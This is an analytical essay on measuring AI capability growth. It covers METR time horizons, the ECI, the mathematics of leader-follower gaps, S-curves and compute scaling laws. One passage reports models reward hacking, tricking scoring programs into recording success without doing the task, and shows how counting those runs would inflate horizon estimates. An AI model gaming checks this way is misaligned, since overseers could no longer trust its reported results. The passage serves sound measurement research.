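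In a further METR update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

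### Where the tasks run out

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its limit was. He quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

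METR's treatment of cheating matters most in this range. Models sometimes trick the scoring program into recording a success without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for these runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

Suppose Alder's model had also tricked the scoring program on three of the 4-hour tasks and four of the 16-hour tasks. If METR counted these runs as successes, the results would be 9, 7, 6 and 5 out of ten, and the 50% horizon would rise from two hours to about 12. If the model had tricked the program on one more task of each length, counting all nine disputed runs out of forty as successes would raise the horizon to about 42 hours, which is about 20 times the original figure and more than twice the length of the longest task.

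The estimate changes so much because successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length. Counting all cheating as failure also has a drawback, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help bracket the abilities of the strongest models. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates, so the top of the scale probably still depends heavily on judgments about how long people would take to complete them.

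### Twice the horizon and twice the capability

Unlike the ECI, time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that the horizon doubled in four months or to compare two models by the ratio of their horizons.

The ratios between horizons also don't necessarily depend on which people are timed. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks from the maintenance of METR's own software. If they were ten times as fast on every task, timing them instead would divide every horizon by ten and leave the ratios unchanged. The ratios would change only if the engineers' advantage varied with the length of the task.

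The horizon is therefore a ratio scale of task length. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, though, and Lewis gives two reasons to doubt that it is in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

His first argument is that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of tasks that a model completes. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the percentage look exponential when measured in hours. For example, if a model that completes 60% of the tasks has a one-hour horizon, a model that completes 66% would have a two-hour horizon, and one that completes 72% would have a four-hour horizon.

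The close match has a mathematical cause. When every model takes the same tasks, the number of tasks a model completes contains nearly all the information the fitted curve uses to estimate its ability, and METR's curve expresses that ability as the logarithm of a time. But Lewis accepts that the result is also partly empirical. METR timed people separately, and models' success rates might not have fallen so regularly as the logarithm of human time increased.

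Lewis suggests that the regularity comes from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, and a less able person needs some multiple of the time a more able person needs. Research on how long people take over test questions broadly supports this. For example, a question from a doctoral mathematics exam might take Lewis weeks and a doctoral student far less time, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If he is right, a steady gain in ability produces an exponential gain in the horizon, and taking the logarithm of the horizon recovers the steady gain.

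His second argument considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. That single release would have added more capability than all earlier AI research put together. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

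Lewis concedes that the Opus comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its interval is very wide. At 80% success, the step is only 40% as large as the total gain before it. However, the problem doesn't depend on one model, because any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier growth. Multiplying every horizon by a constant or adding a constant doesn't remove the problem, because neither changes which of two steps is larger.

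The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't absurd for every quantity. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the latest doubling also adds more transistors than all the earlier ones combined. This seems unremarkable because nobody treats the number of transistors as a measure of a computer's overall ability. Lewis's argument counts against using the horizon as a measure of general capability, but not against a claim about the length of tasks.

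### What buyers pay for

One reply is that hours of work matter most because employers pay for labour by the hour. If a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, economic capability is growing exponentially, even if intelligence is not.

METR's definition of a task makes this doubtful. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A company can therefore already give all of its one-hour jobs to a model with a one-hour horizon, if it can tolerate the failures. A two-hour horizon adds the jobs that take one to two hours and can't be split into shorter ones. Its added value depends on how many such jobs the company has, which the horizon doesn't measure.

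The measured effects on programmers' productivity are also small compared with the growth in time horizons. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found productivity changes ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

Paid work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful.

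Figures from inside a laboratory also suggest that horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

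Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show METR's chart badly overstates both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. The figures support his first claim. If we draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using the geometric midpoint of each range, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far less than a working week.

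The measured speed of improvement depends on the success rate. In this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve also gets flatter. Both 80% values are very uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, but they fit Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart.

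METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The ratio gap between two companies can therefore differ between software and other fields. Some fields may have no useful horizon. On questions about videos, for example, METR found that the time people needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

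### Testing whether equal ratios are equal steps

Even if capability isn't proportional to the horizon, equal ratios between horizons could still represent equal gains in capability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula assumes this, because the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time.

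Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026, using METR's public results for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that could bend but not go down, and used the same curve for every system. If METR's assumption were correct, the curve would be a straight line.

They also fitted a more elaborate version in which tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty, and which allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. A system's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six different tasks.

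Nguyen and Fithian tested the fits by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They compared their two fits with a version of METR's formula that uses the same slope for every system. That version predicted better than the original formula on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and both of their fits did better than that version on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three fits gave nearly the same curve, and for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error.

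The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. If Alder's model had a horizon of 15 minutes and Birch's had a horizon of 4, the ratio gap would be nearly four, yet the two models would have similar chances of success on tasks of any length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

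For tasks that take humans more than half an hour, equal ratios of human time do seem to correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty. This is some evidence that the logarithm of the horizon is an interval scale for these tasks. The evidence is stronger than it is for the ECI, because human time provides a check from outside the models' scores. But the conclusion still depends on measuring difficulty by the logarithm of the odds, and it only covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, the longest in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks.

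Their results do not change the finding that the horizon grows exponentially, because the fits do not use release dates. But after they stretched and shifted the scale of each system's estimated ability, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring general ability on its tasks instead of the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Lewis similarly observed that the horizon gives much the same information as the percentage of tasks completed.

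### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that they may share a flaw, in which case their agreement would not confirm that progress sped up. If newer and harder tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress will look faster once models reach the newer tests.

Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks in METR's suite are very short single actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a set of longer tasks. Scores began to rise faster once models had passed about 25%, where the single actions end and HCAST begins. A model fails a longer task if it fails any step, so small differences in reliability can become large differences in success.

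Lewis also points to signs that one curve fits the two kinds of task badly. The curve predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve, and the trend is steeper when METR uses HCAST alone. He also notes that, oddly, counting Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

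The tests in the ECI changed similarly. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 on cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. Removing the penalty on large values from Epoch AI's fit widens the difference in slope between newer and older benchmarks, making the newer ones about twice as steep. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

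Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The index may have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes, and older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most models in the data are recent and score close to the maximum on them. He chose the start of 2024 as a rough dividing line and had to look up some release dates himself. He did not recalculate the index using only older or only newer benchmarks, because he thought the smaller samples would probably hide any change in the trend.

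His explanation is harder to apply to horizons than to the ECI. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and a steeper curve through the same point doesn't change it. Sharper tests can change the estimate only by making the curve fit badly, and in the Opus 4.6 example the resulting error is about a quarter. But doubling every 89 days instead of every 196 produces a more than twentyfold difference over two years.

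A change in how human time relates to difficulty, such as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, could have a larger effect. Frontier models crossed that stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, which Lee puts at 40 minutes. Horizons probably grew faster than ability during that period. But the flat stretch cannot explain the next 14 months, when the longest horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

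Nguyen and Fithian did not test Lewis's explanation, because their fits give every task the same slope. Someone could test it with METR's public data by fitting separate slopes for the single actions and the HCAST tasks, then checking whether the acceleration remains.

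## What the curves would have to look like for a gap to grow exponentially

METR's doubling times describe only the frontier, but a gap depends on both the leader's curve and the follower's. If the leader's horizon doubles every four months, the follower may be falling behind, keeping pace or catching up, and in all three cases the difference in hours can grow for years.

### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

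A quantity y grows exponentially if its rate of increase is always the same proportion of its current size:

y′ = ky

Here y′ is the rate of increase and k is a constant. The solution is y(t) = y(0)e^(kt), which doubles every 0.693/k units of time. Taking logarithms gives ln y(t) = ln y(0) + kt. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps represent equal multiplications.

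A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period grows exponentially, to 2, 4 and 8. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each period, so it goes to 2, 3 and 4, and its line gets flatter on a logarithmic axis. Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate, k, keeps rising. A quantity that doubles in one period, quadruples in the next and grows eightfold in the one after goes to 2, 8 and 64, and its line bends upwards on the same axis. Hyperbolic growth, the extreme version, would reach infinity at a finite date, so no real quantity can follow it up to that date.

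S-shaped growth speeds up at first and then levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe its most common form, the logistic curve, with the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where L is a ceiling. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. At half the ceiling the curve reaches its inflection point, where the gains per year stop rising and start to shrink.

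A gap grows exponentially if the same definition holds when y is the gap. This depends on whether we measure the gap as a difference, a ratio, a difference of logarithms or a lag.

### Equal growth rates and a fixed lag

Suppose Alder's time horizon doubles every four months and Birch reaches every level four months after Alder.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Difference | Ratio gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
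| 0 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 | 4 months |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 16 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 4 months |

The difference grows sixteenfold in sixteen months, yet Birch is no further behind in time. If T is the doubling time and ℓ is the lag, Birch's horizon is always Alder's multiplied by 2^(−ℓ/T). This gives

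ratio gap = 2^(ℓ/T)

difference = Alder's horizon × (1 − 2^(−ℓ/T))

Nothing in the first formula changes over time. In the second, the bracketed term is constant, so the difference grows at the same rate as Alder's horizon, however short the lag. If Birch were only one month behind, the difference would be 16% of Alder's horizon instead of 50%, but it would still double every four months.

The difference can even grow while the follower catches up. Suppose Alder starts with a horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every four months, and Birch starts with one minute that doubles every three. After three years, Alder's horizon is 8,192 minutes and Birch's is 4,096. The difference has grown from 15 minutes to 68 hours, while the ratio has fallen from 16 to 2 and the lag from 16 months to four. After another year, the two horizons are equal.

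So a gap in hours that grows exponentially is weak evidence that the leader is getting further ahead. In the fixed-lag example, Alder can always do some tasks that Birch can't, and those tasks keep getting longer, but Birch can do each of them four months later. Four months alone with a very capable model may be more useful than four months with a weak one, but the extra benefit would have to come from what the model can do, since Alder's lead is still four months.

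### A leader that grows faster

Now suppose both companies start at one hour, but Alder's horizon doubles every four months and Birch's every six.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Ratio gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 | 0 months |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 24 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 4 | 8 months |
| 36 | 512 hours | 64 hours | 8 | 12 months |

The ratio gap now grows exponentially, doubling every year. If the two growth rates are k_A and k_B, dividing one exponential by the other gives

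ratio gap at time t = ratio gap at the start × e^((k_A − k_B)t)

The logarithm of the ratio gap, which is the difference between the two logarithms, therefore grows linearly. Here the ratio gap doubles every year.

The lag grows linearly too. In month 24, Birch is at 16 hours, which Alder reached in month 16, so the backward-looking lag is 8 months. In general, this lag grows by 1 − k_B/k_A months each month, which is a third of a month here. Birch needs until month 36 to match the 64 hours Alder had in month 24, so the forward-looking lag is 12 months, and it grows by half a month each month.

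A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, which happens when the follower stops improving. It therefore can't grow exponentially for long, whatever the leader does, but a forward-looking lag has no such limit.

### A difference of logarithms that grows exponentially

The strongest claim would be that the difference of logarithms itself grows exponentially. For example, Alder's horizon might be twice Birch's this year, four times next year, 16 times the year after and 256 times the year after that. Measured in doublings, the gap would grow from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8.

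Alder's horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially. If the logarithm of its horizon rose only linearly, and Birch's horizon didn't shrink, the difference of logarithms could rise no faster than linearly, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any linear growth.

The gap in doublings can grow exponentially even if Birch stays a fixed time behind Alder. Suppose Alder's horizon has doubled 4 times from one minute by the end of one year, 8 times by the end of the next and 16 times by the end of the year after that, and Birch follows the same curve one year behind. Birch's totals are then 2, 4 and 8, so the gap grows from 2 doublings to 4 and then 8. This is the fixed-lag example again, with doublings in place of hours. If Birch's horizon instead kept doubling at a constant rate, its lag would eventually grow by almost a month every month.

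### The same gap in points and in hours

The ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

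Suppose Alder scores 150 on the index and Birch scores 145, and both gain 15 points a year. Suppose also that a score of 150 corresponds to a one-hour horizon, and that the horizon doubles with every 5 points. Birch's horizon is then half an hour, and both horizons double every four months. After sixteen months, the scores are 170 and 165, and the horizons are 16 hours and 8 hours. The gap in scores is still 5 points, while the gap in horizons has grown sixteenfold, from half an hour to 8 hours, and both descriptions are accurate.

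The conversion is only approximate. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 and has a horizon about 60 times as long, which is almost six doublings, or about 4 points per doubling. Using 4 instead of 5 would change how fast the gap in hours grows, but not whether it grows exponentially. If the number of points per doubling changed as models improved, a straight line on the index would no longer correspond to exponential growth in hours.

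An index that rises linearly also gives a simple formula for the lag. If the leader gains b points a year, its score ℓ years ago was bℓ points lower than it is today. The backward-looking lag is the ℓ at which that earlier score equals the follower's score now, so bℓ must equal the score gap:

lag in years = score gap / leader's points per year

Epoch AI finds that reasoning models' scores rise by 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days and a 7-point gap is a lag of six months. At the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, the same gap would be a lag of 14 months. A constant score gap therefore means a shorter lag when the frontier speeds up. The forward-looking lag uses the follower's slope instead of the frontier's. For horizons, the lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two models.

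The formula's accuracy depends on the slope estimate. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's score rises by 25 points a year if Claude Mythos Preview is included and by 18.1 if it isn't. A 7-point gap behind Anthropic would therefore be a lag of 3.4 months with that model included and 4.6 months without it.

### Telling the cases apart

Plotting the score gap, or the logarithm of the ratio gap, against time can distinguish the three possibilities. If the follower stays a fixed time behind an exponentially growing leader, the plot is flat. If the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by a constant amount, the plot is a rising straight line. If the difference of logarithms grows exponentially, the plot curves upwards, and so does the leader's line on a logarithmic axis.

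The amount of data needed depends on how noisy the scores are. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table lie on average about 0.9 points from the trend line, and the gap between two models includes the scatter of both. If each measured gap is off by about 2 points in a random direction, and analysts compare the companies every three months, the 95% margin of error on the gap's yearly growth would be about ±5 points after one year, ±2 points after two years, and ±1.2 points after three.

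If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower 12, the gap grows by 2 points a year. One year of data is too little to detect this growth, two years are borderline, and three should be enough. These estimates are optimistic, because the same model often leads in several comparisons, and any error in its score affects them all. By late 2026, there were only about two years of data on reasoning models.

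Upward curvature also takes time to detect. If a 5-point gap doubles every year, then halfway through the first year it falls only 0.4 points below a straight line between the year's endpoints. The midpoint difference grows to 2.5 points over two years and to more than 8 over three. Analysts therefore need data covering two or three doublings of the gap, which would take four to six years if the gap doubled every two years.

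Staggered release dates can make a constant gap appear to grow. Suppose both companies improve by 14 points a year and Birch is always six months behind, so the true gap is always 7 points. Each releases a model every six months, and Birch's releases fall halfway between Alder's. The gap between their best models is 3.5 points just after a Birch release and 10.5 just after an Alder release. Someone who measured just before and just after an Alder release would conclude that the gap had tripled.

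In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI filled in daily values between releases so that a burst of minor releases would not look like faster progress. It then fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this with one more observation added each time. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was roughly two to three times as steep.

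Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. If the slope changed only once, in 2024, the leader is still growing exponentially in hours. For a gap measured as a difference of logarithms to grow exponentially, the leader would have to grow faster than that, as it would if the curve kept bending upward.

Errors that all point the same way don't average out with more data. METR (2026) found that the fitting mistake it corrected in March had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. That exaggerates both growth over time and the ratio gap between a strong leader and a weak follower. Random error is also large: METR (2026) describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between models. If horizons double every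 four months, a factor of two is equivalent to four months of lag.

### The early part of an S-curve

If the leader is on an S-curve, a gap that looks exponential will eventually close. Suppose Alder and Birch follow the same logistic curve, with Alder four months ahead, a ceiling of 100 hours and an initial doubling time of four months. The difference between them grows almost exponentially at first, peaks at about 17 hours, when Alder is at 59 hours and Birch at 41, and then shrinks towards zero. The ratio gap falls throughout, from about 2 towards 1.

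Early data give little warning of this because, as Sandberg and colleagues explain, they contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. Some S-curves are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free measurements before that point could not reveal where the ceiling is.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the more favourable case of a true logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They took five slightly noisy points from before the inflection, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they knew the growth rate in advance. Both averages are close to 1, but they had assumed a ceiling between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and they warn that any single estimate is far less certain. Fitted S-curves also tend to place the inflection close to the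 present, as happened in decades of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 frontier models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted much more closely than METR's exponential. But the comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the latest models most of the weight, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

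A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's values for o3 and GPT-5, which were released on either side of the inflection date, imply a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so this curve was probably wrong, although the wide uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 overlaps that range.

Their second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic abilities by another for reasoning, is harder to dismiss. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off. The 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reported in November shows no levelling, but a few months of data with estimated task lengths can't rule it out. Ge and colleagues are right that a series of S-curves can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

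The appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that predicting when or whether a trend will plateau is essentially impossible if it shows no signs of levelling off. It favors a plain exponential because 12 frontier models are too few to support curves with more parameters.

A later reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's newer results: an exponential, an S-curve and two that bend upwards. All four fitted the past data about equally well. The exponential was projected to reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 and one of the upward-bending curves in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reached it. The data also contained no information about whether growth would become infinite at a finite date.

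| | Equal growth rates, fixed lag | Leader grows faster at a steady rate | Difference of logarithms grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's curve on a logarithmic axis | Straight | Straight | Bends upwards |
| Difference in hours | Grows exponentially | Approaches exponential growth at the leader's rate | Grows faster than exponentially |
| Ratio gap | Constant | Grows exponentially | Grows faster than exponentially |
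| Difference of logarithms | Constant | Grows linearly | Grows exponentially |
| Backward-looking lag | Constant | Grows linearly | Constant if the follower traces the same curve later, otherwise it can grow |
| Evidence against it | A lasting rise or fall in the lag | A ratio gap that stays flat or shrinks | A leader whose doubling time stops shrinking |
| Data needed | About three years to rule out a drift of 2 ECI points a year | About three years to detect a drift of 2 ECI points a year | Two or three doublings of the gap |

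## How a gap in computing power turns into a gap in capability

The growth rates of Alder and Birch have so far been assumptions. Real developers grow at different rates partly because some can buy far more computing power than others. If one company's spending on compute grows exponentially and its rival's stays flat, the ratio between their compute grows exponentially too. Whether the capability gap also grows exponentially depends on how much the extra compute improves capability.

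### Why a fixed budget can catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that "meek" models, which developers train on small fixed budgets, will eventually come close to the best models. Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Loss falls as a power of training compute:

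L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is compute and L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With this α, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above L₀, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

A developer on a fixed budget still improves because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by another 2.8. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods and data, therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 (1.4 × 2.8) a year on a constant budget. The leader benefits from the same two trends and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute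 grows 14-fold a year.

If both start with compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is

A(g_h g_a)^(−αt) C₀^(−α) − A(g_h g_a g_i)^(−αt) C₀^(−α)

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. The floor L₀ cancels out. Each year the follower loses 19% of its remaining loss above the floor and the leader loses 34%. The leader pulls ahead at first, but soon it has little left to gain, while the follower keeps improving.

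With a starting budget of $1,000, the leader and the follower both begin 0.85 above the floor. The gap between them peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader uses about 340,000 times as much compute as the follower.

The time to the peak is the same for every budget, measured from when that budget was last enough to train a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost. The time to the peak depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

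Few people care about loss for its own sake, so the paper also converts loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gap in scores also rises and then falls. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer.

They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. With the figures above, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and 220 after twenty years. Even 220 tokens is only about a paragraph, so a gap of 0.01 in loss may still matter to someone.

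People who only want to run models may catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on falling prices, that a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. A model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the loss of the best model a user can run falls quickly until they can afford to run the frontier model itself.

Their evidence on past gaps is weaker than their theory. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores (a harder version of MMLU) of the best model overall and the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had shrunk markedly. But a low price doesn't show that a model was trained with little compute. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The gap at a fixed price was widest in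 2023 and 2024, while their training formula predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will peak around 2027.

### Converging and non-converging metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three researchers who wrote the earlier paper, examines which other measures behave like loss. It finds that on many measures the gap never closes, which weakens the earlier conclusion.

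By a metric they mean a curve P(C) that relates a score to effective compute. The curve must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises, which is reasonable because a developer can discard a new model that is worse than the old one. Suppose the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, both from C₀. The metric is converging if

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

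for every starting point and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. If the gap doesn't always vanish, the metric is non-converging, even if the gap merely settles at a constant. Fogelson and colleagues call the two kinds "meek" and "mighty".

On any metric with an upper limit, the gap between the leader's score and the follower's shrinks toward zero. The leader's score keeps rising but can't exceed the limit, so it levels off. The follower's compute also grows without end, so its score follows the same curve and levels off at the same value later. If errors in a benchmark's answer key make the curve level off at 93%, for example, both developers end up at 93%.

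For metrics with no upper limit, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A metric converges if it grows more slowly than that and doesn't if it grows as fast or faster. (The theorem also requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out curves that wobble forever.)

Taking logarithms twice shows where this line comes from. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. A second logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so on an axis marked in log log C, the leader's lead approaches a fixed distance. The gap in the metric is roughly that distance multiplied by the slope of the metric's curve on this axis. The gap disappears only if the slope falls to zero, which happens exactly when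 the metric grows more slowly than log log C.

Very few unbounded measures grow as slowly as log log C, where C is compute. With base-10 logarithms, log log C rises from 1 to 2 only when C rises from 10^10 to 10^100. In practice, then, the main question is whether the measure has an upper limit.

Whether a capability measure converges, or levels off as compute grows, can depend on which kind of compute is growing. Elo ratings have no maximum, and Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of board games in which ratings rise steadily with training compute. But in one of those studies, letting a trained program compute for longer during play eventually stopped improving its rating.

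### The same compute gap on four scales

Suppose Birch and Alder both start with an effective compute of 1, and each year Birch's triples while Alder's grows twelvefold. The ratio of Alder's compute to Birch's then quadruples every year. The table shows Alder's lead on four metrics.

| Year | Ratio of compute | Score out of 100, equal to 100(1 − C^(−0.2)) | ln ln C | log₂ C | √C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
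| 1 | 4 | 19 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 | 0.82 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 0.82 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 25 | 0.82 | 10 | 483 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 10 | 0.82 | 20 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 | 0.82 | 40 | 62 billion |

The columns describe the same two companies and differ only in how they measure capability. On the bounded score, the gap peaks in the third year and then shrinks towards zero. On ln ln C it stays constant, and on log₂ C it grows by two points a year. On √C it grows exponentially, and the ratio between the two companies' values doubles every year.

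So an exponentially growing gap in compute produces an exponentially growing gap in capability only if capability is roughly a power of compute. The ECI rises with the logarithm of compute, so Alder's lead on it would grow linearly, by about 0.23 of the index's original units a year. The time horizon looks more like a power of compute, so the lead would grow exponentially on that scale.

### One skill, two measures

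A single skill often has both a converging and a non-converging metric. Accuracy on a fixed test is the simplest case. If a model must get T tokens right to answer a question, and we treat the tokens as independent, its chance of success is about e^(−LT), where L is now the loss above the floor. When errors are rare, the error rate ε is close to LT and falls as a power of compute, which gives

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − constant

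With logarithms in base 10, the left side of the formula is the number of nines of reliability, which is two for 99% accuracy and three for 99.9%. Accuracy converges because it can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines has no upper limit and keeps growing with log C.

The lead in nines may grow very slowly, though. With α = 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Alder's compute advantage over Birch quadruples each year, so Alder would gain one extra nine on Birch roughly every 11 years. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave a much higher figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a million times as much compute for each halving. At that rate, an extra nine would take about 33 years.

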